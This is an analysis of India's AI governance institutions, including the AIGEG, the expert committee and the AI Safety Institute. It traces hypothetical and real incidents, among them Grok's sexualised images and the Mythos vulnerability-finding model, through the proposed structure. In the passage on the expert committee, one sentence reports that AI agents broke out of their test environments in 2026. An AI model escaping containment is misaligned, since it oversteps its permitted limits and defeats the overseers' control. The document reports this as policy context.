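The TPEC is supposed to brief the AIGG on "potential risks and regulatory gaps", and the AISI is supposed to analyse "the emerging risks of AI and potential regulatory gaps". These tasks are practically the same, and the AIGG has a similar function itself. Both bodies also have international work. The TPEC advises on diplomacy, and the AISI attends meetings of safety institutes. The Guidelines list both under "advisory bodies" in their table of institutions and give them a single shared function of briefing and advising the AIGG.

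In the preface to the Guidelines, the PSA assigned "strategic oversight" to the TPEC and the AIGG, and "technical validation & safety research" to the AISI. The drafting committee also wanted the institute to send its risk assessments to the TPEC, but did not propose that the TPEC send anything back. The institute would therefore most likely produce evidence, and the committee would turn it into advice. This fits their resources, because the institute has research partners, while the TPEC would have lawyers, officials and security specialists but no laboratory.

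For example, the AISI could measure how often a watermark on an AI-generated image survives when people crop the image, compress it or forward it through a messaging app. If a third of the marks disappeared, the TPEC would consider whether a legal requirement was still worthwhile, what it would cost small developers, and whether other countries were likely to adopt the same standard. The AIGG would then decide what to recommend to MeitY.

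This division is only an inference, and the drafting committee did not follow it consistently. It allowed the AISI to send policy recommendations directly to the AIGG and wanted it to draft guidelines and codes. The AISI and the TPEC could therefore give the AIGG conflicting advice on the same question. Some disagreement would be useful, especially if the TPEC played down a risk that the AISI had measured. The more serious danger is that each body assumes the other is studying a problem. A short written agreement could prevent this by making the AISI responsible for a list of risks and requiring the TPEC to respond to each assessment.

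A weak institute would also undermine the committee. If the AISI has no test results to offer, the TPEC will have to rely on its members' own knowledge and on what companies choose to tell them.

### How independent the advice would be

MeitY, which is also responsible for promoting AI, would choose the TPEC's members and runs the AISI through the IndiaAI Mission. It can influence the advice without censoring anyone, by appointing people who already share its outlook or by leaving an awkward subject off the agenda.

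The drafting committee is a precedent for the expert committee. Only three of its eleven members had no listed government affiliation. Five worked for MeitY or the IndiaAI Mission, two came from NITI Aayog, and one came from the telecommunications department. The pool of advisers is also small. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a page from a responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras, lists positions on the PSA's advisory group and on a MeitY committee on deepfakes. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, also sat on the deepfakes committee, alongside three ministry officials and a representative of an industry body.

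Overlapping membership is hard to avoid in a specialised field, and it makes rules on conflicts of interest more important. A professor whose laboratory has a grant from the IndiaAI Mission might have to advise on whether the mission is working. A lawyer might advise on liability while representing a developer. The Guidelines do not require TPEC members to declare such interests or withdraw from a discussion, and they do not require the committee to publish its advice. NewKerala's account of the white paper does not mention any such rules either.

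MeitY's April 2026 order creating the committee, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), contains no such rules on publication or conflicts of interest. It makes the ministry's own secretary the chair and gives seats to industry associations. Tech Observer noted that companies will have their associations present when the committee discusses technical and policy questions.

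There is a reasonable case for keeping advisers close to the ministry. Officials might not read a report from an independent committee, even an excellent one. Advisers close to the ministry see proposals early, when changes are still easy to make, and they know which ones officials have already tried. Officials are franker with people they trust, and some of the subject matter, such as weaknesses in the power grid, should not become public. MeitY is also responsible for the Information Technology Act, so advice on amending it would reach the people who can draft the amendment.

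Recent events partly support this argument. The drafting committee, which has many ties to the ministry, recommended the TPEC in November 2025, and MeitY created it within six months. The order repeats the Guidelines' briefing subjects almost word for word. However, this advice was easy to take because it gave the ministry a new committee with little downside, so advice that MeitY disliked would be a better test.

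In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access in a newspaper article, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. Ravindran was by then a member of the TPEC. The article gives only Ravindran and Joshi's opinion and does not show whether the rest of the committee agreed or what the committee told the government.

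The argument for closeness is also limited in this design because the TPEC is supposed to advise the whole AIGG, not just MeitY. If the Home Ministry or the Competition Commission disagreed with MeitY, it would have good reason to doubt experts MeitY had picked. Publishing a summary of each piece of advice after a fixed delay, with exceptions for security, would let the other members judge the advice for themselves and still leave the advisers free to speak candidly beforehand.

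Independence matters more for the AI Safety Institute than for the expert committee, because a test result is of little use if people suspect the tester wanted a particular answer. The IndiaAI Mission funds Indian foundation models, partly in return for equity, and also runs the institute that would test them. A poor result would embarrass the mission and could reduce the value of its investment. The institute should at least publish its methods and results so that researchers outside the government can repeat the tests.

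## Three incidents followed through the proposed structure

MeitY's drafting committee proposed that the regulator or ministry in charge of a field watch for harm there and enforce the law, that MeitY regulate AI in general, and that the AIGG coordinate policy. How well this division works depends on the incident. The lending and software cases below are hypothetical, though the powers in them are real. The case involving X's chatbot Grok happened in January 2026.

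### How the government would hear of an incident

India already has compulsory reporting for cyber incidents. CERT-In created the six-hour reporting duty in April 2022 under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. It handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025, according to *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a brief from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank. Telecom operators must also notify the telecommunications department within six hours and describe the extent of an attack within twenty-four (Bharadwaj, *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025*, 2025). These duties apply to attacks and breaches, so a bank whose own model treats applicants unfairly, with no intruder involved, has nothing to report to CERT-In.

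The proposed AI incident database would cover such cases. MeitY's committee wanted a federated system, in which sector regulators and other authorised bodies keep their own databases and a national system searches them all. An official could then ask how many cases of discrimination occurred last year across banking, insurance and health care. Such a search works only if everyone records incidents in the same format. If the Reserve Bank files a case under "bias" and the health authority files a similar one under "model error", the search will miss one. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body, has drafted a common format for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure.

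CERT-In needs a report within hours because an attack may still be spreading. The database is for finding patterns, so a report a month late is still useful. The committee thought organisations would be more open if they could report in confidence and "without the threat of penalties".

Sector regulators would keep many of the local databases, so a bank would be admitting its mistake to the authority that can punish it. The committee did not say whether the Reserve Bank could open a case based on such a report. Unless the Reserve Bank promised in writing not to, a cautious bank would probably not report. Some incidents would also fall under both systems. For example, a bank whose fraud-detection model fails because an attacker has corrupted its training data must report the incident to CERT-In within six hours, and could then choose whether to report it to the database.

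A February 2026 summary of the Guidelines by the government's Press Information Bureau still listed a working database as a medium-term task, with only the groundwork due in the short term.

### A constructed case: a biased lending model

Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring model from a software company, which trained it on fifteen years of past loans. During those years the bank seldom lent to members of one Scheduled Tribe (an officially recognised indigenous group). The model does not use tribe as an input, but it uses home address and type of work, which are good proxies for tribe. It rejects 60 per cent of applicants from the tribe and 30 per cent of other applicants with similar incomes and repayment records.

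A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, so she is unlikely to discover the pattern. The bank could discover it by comparing rejection rates, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has begun to expect this kind of check. Its June 2026 draft guidance on model risk asked lenders to look for discriminatory outputs, assess fairness, and recalibrate or redesign a model that fails, according to the newsletter All About Fintech's *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidance*. The draft also required lenders to tell customers when AI drives a financial decision, according to *RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), by the industry body DSCI.

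The RBI's guidance, issued on 3 December, calls for a risk framework approved by the bank's board and for independent validation of models from outside providers, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The bank in this example therefore could not excuse itself by saying that the software company built the model. *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (Raj, 2026) reports that the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, had already told bankers in August that the bank, not the algorithm, is ultimately accountable for a decision.

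The bank would investigate first. Under the June draft, a lender that found a model too risky would have to add controls, restrict its use, repair it or retire it, and then report to its board's risk committee, according to The Star's *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026). That report would stay inside the bank, so the RBI might learn of the bias only from a complaint or an inspection. The RBI would learn of it sooner if it adopted its own committee's proposal that banks report AI failures to it, and the national database could then query those reports.

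Once the RBI knew, it would have the strongest powers of any body in this case, because it supervises the bank and can penalise it. Its powers over the software company are much weaker. RBI (2026) lists eleven kinds of institution that the draft covered, from commercial banks to credit information companies, and software suppliers are not among them. If the same company sold a similar model to employers, the RBI could do nothing about it.

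The Data Protection Board would consider the narrower question of whether the bank had obtained and used the applicants' data lawfully. If the bank took data without consent, or collected it for one purpose and used it for another, the Board could act, provided the relevant parts of the data protection act were in force. But if the applicants agreed to a credit check and the data were accurate, the bank might have used an unfair model without breaking the act. MeitY's committee wrote that the Board can investigate harm from the misuse of AI-driven profiling. That might cover this case, though the bank would surely contest it.

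It is also unclear which law the discrimination itself would break. The committee's annex on AI harms lists statutes against discrimination in hiring but has no entry for lending. The RBI's guidance may well be the rejected applicants' best protection, but it is addressed to banks, so it does not obviously give applicants a claim of their own.

The AISI could help by supplying a fairness test suited to India or by checking the bank's results. It could get access to the bank only if the RBI asked for its help or the bank volunteered.

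This leaves the AIGG with no part in the individual case, but it could help with a wider problem afterwards. To compare rejection rates, the bank must know which applicants belong to the tribe, and data minimisation discourages it from asking. The RBI and the Data Protection Board could give banks contradictory instructions. The AIGG could get them to publish a joint position on when a lender may hold such data for testing, who may see it and when the lender must delete it. It could also ask the insurance regulator whether insurers use models from the same supplier. Both steps would be worthwhile, though they would not get an applicant a loan. The group that the government created in April 2026 would find this work harder because, as Nadkarni pointed out, neither the RBI nor the Data Protection Board has a seat on it.

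### A documented case: Grok in January 2026

Around the new year, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women, often from photographs the women had posted themselves. The government learned of this from public complaints. On 2 January 2026 Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of the upper house and of parliament's IT committee, said she had taken the matter to the IT minister, according to Deccan Herald's *MeitY flags misuse of X's AI tool Grok* (2026). MeitY sent a notice to X's chief compliance officer the same day.

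The notice relied on the liability shield in section 79 of the Information Technology Act. A platform keeps the shield only if it meets certain duties under the IT Rules of 2021. For example, it must remove sexual content within 24 hours of a complaint and use technology to stop such material from spreading. MeitY alleged that X had failed in these duties. According to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026), it ordered X to:

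- review Grok's technical design and governance, including how it handles prompts and images and what safeguards it has;
- remove the unlawful images and suspend the accounts responsible;
- report within 72 hours on what it had done, including whether it had reported offences to the authorities as criminal procedure law requires.

MeitY's notice warned that X could lose its safe-harbour protection, but did not propose a fine. Losing that protection would expose the company and its officers to prosecution under obscenity and child-protection laws, though a prosecutor would still have had to bring a case and win it before either could be punished.

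X replied at length about its policies but left out the details of what it had removed and how it would prevent a repeat. The ministry called the reply inadequate and asked again. On 11 January, government sources told the news agency PTI that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised not to allow obscene imagery in future, according to ThePrint's *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). The sources gave no findings from the technical review.

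This was fast, and the removals mattered most for the women concerned, but the legal basis is weaker. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* noted that X kept its immunity, and that this immunity assumes a passive platform, whereas Grok's output depends on training data and filters that the company controls. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the ministry has no power under the act or the rules to issue general compliance directions, and called its response ad hoc. Because X complied, no court had to rule on the point. Officials had said that Grok was not a neutral feature of the platform, according to The Hans India's *X blocks 3,500 posts, deletes 600 accounts*, yet MeitY's notice treated X as an intermediary throughout.

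Other authorities had smaller roles. MeitY sent copies of the notice to the Home Ministry and to the national commissions for women and for child rights, among others. The police could pursue individual users, with help from the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre. The Data Protection Board could probably have contributed little in many of the cases even if it had been fully operational, because the data protection act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves.

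Nobody outside X seems to have tested Grok. MeitY asked the company to review its own product and then had to judge the answer. The AISI would have been well suited to test it, and needed no special access because Grok was open to the public. It could have sent the same few hundred requests in English, Hindi and Tamil before and after X's changes, and counted how many produced an indecent image. MeitY could then have told X exactly which requests still did.

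An AIGG would not have sped up the response. A group of fourteen or more members could hardly have met, let alone agreed, in the hours between Chaturvedi's statement and the notice. It might have been useful later. MeitY's notice concerned one company, and the AIGG could have asked the AISI to put the same requests to every popular image tool. The group could also have pressed for an answer on whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary, which the government was still answering with "it depends" in July. But MeitY is responsible for that act and could have settled its own position without a group. The two national commissions, which know most about the victims, are not listed as members of the committee.

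The incident database would also have been of limited help. The OECD logged the case in its public incident monitor (*X Removes Obscene AI-Generated Content After Government Warning*, 2026). Whether the Indian database would include it depends on which of the committee's two definitions applies. The main text of the Guidelines borrows the OECD's definition, which covers harm from the use of an AI system. The glossary instead describes a system that "malfunctions, produces unintended outcomes, or behaves unpredictably". A chatbot that makes an indecent image because a user asked for one has arguably done none of these things. Deliberate misuse is common enough that the committee should have used the wider definition in both places.

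### A constructed case: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer announces that it will release a general-purpose model to the public in six weeks. The model can find serious flaws in widely used banking and power-grid software and write the code to exploit them.

India faced something close to this in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such abilities. The company withheld the model from the public and shared it with about fifty companies through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. In the constructed case, the developer plans no such restriction.

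The developer would have no duty to warn any Indian authority. CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule applies only after an incident has occurred, so it would not cover a model that could cause one next month. Officials would probably learn of the plan from the announcement.

Several bodies would then help the likely victims prepare, much as they did in April. CERT-In would issue a warning. According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), CERT-In published one on 26 April that it rated high-severity, advising organisations to assume attackers could exploit every new critical flaw in common software "within hours, not weeks". CERT-In can demand incident reports, but Bharadwaj wrote that it has no enforcement or investigative functions.

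The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) would deal with the operators of power, banking, telecom and health systems. Section 70A of the Information Technology Act makes it responsible for protecting these systems. It is part of a technical intelligence agency that reports to the national security adviser. It could send operators alerts and guidance on what to repair first, but its remit does not cover the developer.

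Sector regulators would address their own industries. On 27 April the RBI sent commercial banks an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats, and it issued another for payment companies, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026).

The National Security Council Secretariat would coordinate all this. Since September 2024 the government's rules on the division of business have given it "overall coordination and strategic direction for cybersecurity", and its national cybersecurity coordinator is the contact point for every ministry. Takshashila Institution called the coordinator's lack of executive authority a crucial limitation. In April 2026 it was the finance minister and the IT minister who chaired a meeting with the banks, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026).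 Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* (2026) reported that officials from the RBI and CERT-In attended.

Testing was India's weak point. Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Mythos six days after the announcement, showing that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. India had no access to the model at that stage. By late May the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their own products for flaws that Mythos could find, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Those checks help to protect banks, but they do not measure what the model can do, as a public institute's evaluation would. In the constructed case, India's AISI could ask the developer for early access, and the developer could refuse.

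No body in the proposed structure could delay the release or require tests before it. This kind of model seems a reasonable exception to the committee's advice against mandatory approvals, but no regulator has the power to require approval.

India does require advance approval for some technology. In December 2020 a cabinet committee approved a security directive for telecoms. Under it, the national cybersecurity coordinator decides which suppliers and products are trusted, subject to approval by a committee under the deputy national security adviser. The telecommunications department then amended telecom licences so that operators may connect only trusted equipment. The scheme works because telecom operators need a licence, which the government can amend, whereas AI developers don't need one.

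The government could copy part of the scheme by working through customers. The RBI could tell banks not to use a model until the AISI had tested it, and ministries could apply the same condition to their purchases. This would be sensible for a model that might give banks bad advice, but it would do little about a model that finds software flaws, because attackers would not follow the RBI's rules. The government could also block the service after release. Bharadwaj reported that the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre had blocked more than 2,800 websites and 595 apps. But blocking the service in India would not stop an attacker abroad, and if the developer had published the model's parameters, people would already have copies.

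Foreign governments may have more control than India over who gets such a model. Anthropic extended Glasswing to India, according to Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?*. But Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reported that in July, US export restrictions limited a later model, Mythos 5, to the project's original participants. Officials responded by putting more emphasis on India's own ability to evaluate and secure AI systems. Pradhan's *The Making of a Mythos* (2026), a brief for a defence think tank, also argued that India has to update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. This work is slow and expensive, but India can do it without anyone's permission, and it protects against every such model.

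The AIGG could recommend a law that lets the government demand tests of models with dangerous abilities, and it could make sure that the AISI's findings reach the security agencies. The second task would be difficult because the committee includes the Home Ministry but not the security secretariat, CERT-In or the NCIIPC. The Takshashila Institution proposed a separate task force on advanced AI models under the cybersecurity coordinator, with members from industry and research. This task force would have a clearer job than the AIGG and close ties to the relevant agencies, but it too would only make recommendations.

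### Who does what

The committee's table of institutions does not separate these roles well. It assigns the same functions, including enforcement, to ten ministries and agencies, among them CERT-In. It also leaves out the Data Protection Board, the NCIIPC and the security secretariat. The table below is based on what each body can do, and its last row shows where tasks overlap and where no body is responsible.

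| Body | Rules | Enforcement | Testing | Advice | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY | IT Rules for platforms | Notices; threat to a platform's legal shield | Through the AISI | Guidance on existing law | Lead ministry for AI |
| Sector regulators, such as the RBI | Binding on their own industry | Yes, within their industry | Can make firms validate models | Advisories to firms | Within their sector |
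| Data Protection Board | None | Breaches of the data protection act | None | None | None |
| CERT-In | Duty to report cyber incidents | None, according to Bharadwaj | Approves firms that audit security | Alerts and advisories | Response to cyber incidents |
| NCIIPC | Guidelines for critical systems | No power over developers | Exercises with operators | Alerts to operators | Among critical sectors |
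| National Security Council Secretariat | Drafts cybersecurity policy | Approval of telecom suppliers only | None | Advice to the prime minister | All of cybersecurity |
| Home Ministry and police | None specific to AI | Criminal law; blocking of sites and apps | Forensic analysis | Advisories to states | Among police forces |
| AISI | Drafts only | None | Yes, but no right of access | To the AIGG, the TPEC and firms | With regulators on safety |
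| TPEC | None | None | None | To the AIGG | None |
| AIGG | Non-binding guidelines | None | None | Recommends changes in law | AI policy across government |
| **Overlap or gap** | **Gap:** no rule on releasing a dangerous model | **Overlap:** the RBI and the Board over one bank. **Gap:** suppliers of models | **Gap:** nobody can insist on a test before release | **Overlap:** most bodies give it, with no order of priority | **Overlap:** the AIGG, MeitY and the security secretariat |

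## The bodies India created in April 2026 and what they have done

On 13 April 2026 MeitY created the coordinating group and its expert committee through two office memoranda, the short orders that Indian ministries use to set up committees. The first, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), gave the group a new name, a new chair and three more tasks about jobs and the pace of AI adoption. The redesign seems to have been quick, since on 15 February MeitY was still describing the AIGG as the drafting committee had proposed it.

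### The ten seats

The drafting committee suggested fifteen seats. The AIGEG has ten, and five of them are new. (A secretary, in this table, is the senior civil servant in a department.)

| Seat | Role in the AIGEG | Place in the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of Electronics and IT | Chair | None |
| Minister of State, Electronics and IT | Vice-chair | None |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Member | Chair |
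| Chief Economic Adviser | Member | None |
| Chief executive, NITI Aayog | Member | Member |
| Secretary, Telecommunications | Member | Member |
| Secretary, Economic Affairs | Member | None |
| Secretary, Science and Technology | Member | Member |
| Representative, National Security Council Secretariat | Member | None |
| Secretary, MeitY | Member and convener | Member |

The chair is Ashwini Vaishnaw, who, as Nadkarni pointed out, also runs the ministries of railways and of information and broadcasting. His junior minister at MeitY, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chair. MeitY holds three of the ten seats, compared with one of fifteen under the proposal. One of the three is the convener's, and a convener normally calls the meetings and circulates the papers. The PSA is one of seven ordinary members.

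After MeitY, the finance ministry gained the most. The drafting committee had left it off its list, but it now supplies both the Chief Economic Adviser, who heads the government's team of economists, and the secretary for economic affairs, whose department prepares the annual budget. With that department represented, the group can at least find out whether a plan has funding.

Giving the National Security Council Secretariat a seat is also an improvement, because the secretariat coordinates cybersecurity and the drafting committee had overlooked it. If a developer announced a model that could find flaws in banking software, the AIGEG could consult the secretariat directly and reach CERT-In through its parent ministry, MeitY.

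The group's omissions are harder to defend. The Home Ministry has no seat, so the group would have to discuss deepfake crimes and police use of facial recognition without the ministry responsible for both. The Ministry of External Affairs has no seat either, although the group has to develop "India's position" on AI governance, much of which India negotiates abroad. No regulator is a member. The ministries responsible for labour, education and skills are also left out, even though all three of the group's new tasks involve jobs.

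MeitY may have used a familiar pattern. The India Semiconductor Mission (ISM), its programme for building a chip industry, also has a committee with the IT minister as chair, the junior minister as vice-chair, the PSA as a member and MeitY's secretary as convener, according to ISM's *Advisory Committee*. That arrangement makes more sense for a programme MeitY runs itself than for a group whose first task is to coordinate everyone else. Even the semiconductor committee has a seat for External Affairs.

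The group's legal basis is weak. A deputy secretary at MeitY signed the order with the IT minister's approval, so in effect the minister approved his own appointment as chair of a group that includes officials from other departments. By contrast, the cabinet had approved the PSA's technology group in 2020. A later IT minister could change or abolish the AIGEG with another two-page memorandum. The drafting committee had wanted a permanent body, but the order does not use the word "permanent", and it sets no budget, quorum, meeting schedule or duty to publish. MeitY addressed copies to the members and its own offices, but not to the regulators whose policies the group is to coordinate.

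### Three tasks from the Economic Survey

The AIGEG has nine terms of reference. MeitY copied five from the Guidelines' list of functions and a sixth from their sentence on the group's purpose. The other three come from *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* in the Economic Survey, the annual report on the economy by the Chief Economic Adviser's team. The finance minister tabled the Survey in parliament on 29 January 2026, according to Bhanote's *Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026). That was six days after the official statement on the white paper.

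In this chapter, the economists proposed an AI Economic Council. MeitY gave most of the council's work to the AIGEG, with a few changes:

| | Economic Survey, January 2026 | AIGEG order, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Ten-year plan, made with private firms, showing which jobs and places AI will affect and how many jobs it will automate or augment | The same, with "other stakeholders" as well as industry |
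| Sorting of uses | "Deploy now", "pilot" or "defer"; the council might receive the power to decide | "Deploy", "pilot" or "defer"; no mention of any power |
| Effects on jobs | Assessment before deployment, with plans for affected workers that allow for informal work, varied skills, regional differences and weak safety nets | The same, without the weak safety nets |
| Body responsible | A council separate from the governance group | The governance group itself |

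The economists argued that AI makes capital more productive relative to labour, especially in white-collar services, which gives firms a reason to cut costs by replacing people. The tasks most at risk are in the low-value parts of the service sector. If firms adopt AI too quickly, they may displace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs, but if the government delays adoption to protect jobs, firms may get stuck at low productivity. The economists therefore wanted a council to manage the pace of adoption.

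The same office had already raised this concern in the previous year's Survey. According to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat*, the office argued that India's size and low income per head made the effect on workers more serious, and warned companies that careless adoption would bring strong pressure for regulation.

The economists used US data to model the employment of non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025, allowing for wages, prices, interest rates and output. To test whether economic growth brought more or fewer jobs after December 2022, when generative AI tools were becoming well known, they added a marker for that period and multiplied it by output. The coefficient on that product was about −2.6 in the short run and −0.9 in the long run, compared with close to zero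 in the rest of the private sector. Growth in these services was still creating jobs, but fewer than before.

The Economic Survey rightly presents this as a structural change and not as proof that AI caused it. The end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could have produced a similar pattern, and there are fewer than three years of data after the break. The economists also cited studies that had found no clear disruption of the American labour market. The result is a reason to watch employment closely, but weak support for slowing any particular use of AI in India.

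Sorting uses is the most interesting of the new tasks and probably the most difficult. The order lists four tests of readiness: data, skills, legal frameworks and "capacity for labour adjustment". An insurer that wants to replace its call-centre staff in a small city with AI agents might pass the first three, if it has years of recorded calls, can hire a supplier and the law is clear enough. But if the call centre is the city's largest office employer, the workers will have few other places to go, and the group might choose "pilot" or even "defer". A tool that advises farmers about crop disease in their own language would displace few people, so the group could choose "deploy" if the data were good.

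Safety is not among the four tests. A model used to advise patients on drug doses could pass all four and still make dangerous mistakes, unless the group interpreted "legal frameworks" broadly enough to include safety. The category "defer" also fits awkwardly with the Guidelines' principle that innovation should take priority over restraint, and the order does not specify which should prevail.

Enforcement would be another difficulty. A private insurer does not need the AIGEG's permission, so "defer" would only be advice to it. The government could give the label some force by refusing to fund or buy systems in that category. On data, the economists similarly argued that the state's best lever is access to public datasets, AI programmes, regulatory sandboxes and government contracts. This would work fairly well for a hospital system that wants public money. It would not help with one of the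 economists' larger worries, which was that foreign firms might stop sending work to India's IT companies because AI could do it more cheaply, since a firm such as an American bank does not need the Indian government's approval to do that.

The group would also need to know where companies are using AI. The economists wanted regulations to require transparency reports and product registration, partly to track the rate of deployment. MeitY adopted the roadmap but not these requirements. The AIGEG will therefore depend on what companies volunteer, and a company planning large job cuts has little reason to announce them early.

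MeitY also left out some of the council's principles. The Economic Survey would have required every major AI deployment or policy proposal to show a credible route to social and economic benefit, and given skills policy equal status with technology policy. It called for "strict lines" around surveillance misuse, the monitoring of workers, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions. Elsewhere, it proposed that the AISI set limits on uses such as predictive policing and facial recognition. None of this appears in the AIGEG's terms, so the gap on facial recognition that Sinha criticised in the Guidelines remains.

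There were good reasons to combine the council with the governance group. Many of the same officials would have sat on both, and two bodies could easily have given companies conflicting signals, with one encouraging a use of AI that the other wanted to defer. But ten busy people now have to deal with liability, deepfakes, security and the future of Indian employment. The economists thought employment was a large enough subject for its own institution. Their chief and the economic affairs department each received one seat on the group, which the IT minister chairs.

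### The expert committee as formed

The TPEC has six members. MeitY's order names the ministry's own secretary, a post held by S. Krishnan, as chair. The two academics are Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. Ravindran heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). The other three seats belong to industry associations. According to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026), NASSCOM represents software and services companies, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) concentrates on data protection and cybersecurity, and MAIT represents hardware makers.

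The government described the committee's members as a carefully selected group from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). But half of the seats go to organisations instead of named people, and these organisations decide who attends and could send a different person each time. This makes the committee's expertise hard to judge.

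Machine learning is well covered. Ravindran also brings experience of responsible AI through his centre at IIT Madras, and the secretary can speak for public administration. The coverage of other fields that the Guidelines and the white paper asked for is weaker:

- **Law.** No seat is reserved for a lawyer. An association might send one, but that person would represent companies with a direct interest in how India divides liability among developers, deployers and users.
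- **Cybersecurity.** DSCI covers this field, so it is represented, though only from the industry's side. CERT-In, which receives the incident reports, has no seat.
- **National security and policing.** Nobody represents either on the committee. The security secretariat's seat on the AIGEG makes up for part of this.

The lack of an independent lawyer is the most serious of these. The AIGEG's terms require it to study legal amendments, and by late 2026 the government was planning a whole law. A lawyer who works for neither the ministry nor the companies could have told the group when a proposed definition was too vague for a court to apply or favored one kind of company over another. MeitY could add such a lawyer with a one-page order.

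The committee's tasks are those in the Guidelines, and MeitY apparently did not revise the text to match the new group. MeitY issued the committee's order on the same day as the order that created the AIGEG, but the committee's order still calls the group the "AI Governance Group" and does not mention jobs, the roadmap or the sorting of uses. The AIGEG therefore has three economic tasks for which its expert committee has no instructions and no labour economist. The Chief Economic Adviser's staff could do the analysis, but the committee would then have no part in a third of the group's work.

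### A minister in the chair

Putting a minister in charge solves part of the problem of rank. An IT minister can take a dispute to the cabinet, introduce a bill in parliament and have his own ministry amend the rules for online platforms. If the AIGEG agrees that a chatbot should not count as an intermediary, its chair can act on that, whereas the PSA could only have made a recommendation to the minister.

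Vaishnaw has less authority over the rest of the government. The finance and home ministers are his equals in the cabinet, and the secretaries on the group take instructions from their own ministers. A secretary who disagrees with a decision can avoid objecting in the meeting and then not act on it. Vaishnaw also runs the ministries of Railways and of Information and Broadcasting. The latter could help him on deepfakes and news, but Railways alone would be a full-time job for most ministers.

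The stronger objection is that MeitY, which promotes AI and invests in Indian models, now supplies the chairs of both the coordinating group and the expert committee, and also runs the AISI. Suppose the AISI found that a model supported by the mission gave dangerous medical advice in Hindi. The finding would go to the TPEC, which MeitY's secretary chairs. As the AIGEG's convener, he would also have a large say in whether it reached that group's agenda, and his minister would chair the discussion. Even if nobody suppressed the finding, the group could delay discussing it by putting more welcome business first.

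Some of the group's members could object. The PSA has an office of scientific staff, the Chief Economic Adviser has published more cautious views on AI than MeitY's, and the security secretariat has its own sources of information. But they can raise a problem only if they hear about it, and MeitY controls the two main channels. The PSA would have been a better choice to chair the TPEC. The group would still have had a minister's authority, and its technical advice would have come from someone with no programme to protect.

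The case for leaving out the regulators is stronger than the critics allowed. In April, Nadkarni reported a public discussion about their exclusion, which had raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement was. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* gives the official answer that the group aligns policy while regulators "retain their domain-specific roles". Parliament deliberately gave several regulators some independence from ministers. If the Competition Commission were investigating a large AI company, the commission's chair should probably not attend regular meetings chaired by a minister who wants that company to invest in India. This was much less of a concern when the PSA was the proposed chair, so appointing a minister instead made it harder to include the regulators.

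Even so, the group's first term of reference is to coordinate policy across "ministries, departments and sectoral regulators", so it needs a way to talk to them. It could invite the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board when their subjects come up, or hold a separate meeting of officials below the rank of minister, where regulators could compare drafts without discussing cases. The order provides for neither. Official descriptions give the AIGEG a bigger role than these arrangements suggest. NeGD's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, a page from the government's e-governance division, calls it the "central institutional mechanism" for policy on AI governance.

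### Eight months of work

Neither body has much of a public record. In April, Tech Observer reported that MeitY had not yet announced the TPEC's first meetings or priorities. By early December 2026 the government appeared to have published no minutes or decisions from the AIGEG, no roadmap, no list of uses to deploy or defer, and no advice from the TPEC. The AIGEG may have met in private, as groups of ministers and senior officials often do. Eight months is a short time to plan a decade, but it is long enough to publish a work programme or to classify a few uses as a trial.

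Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working on the group's subjects. In April, MeitY was already facing a dispute over draft changes to the rules for online platforms. According to Nadkarni, the draft would require labels on AI-generated video to stay visible throughout and platforms to embed permanent identifiers in AI-generated content. The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, wanted the draft withdrawn because they saw it as a threat to press freedom. The Guidelines had called for the coordinating group and the TPEC to review this subject. Both bodies were probably too new to have shaped the draft, but they could have examined the objections.

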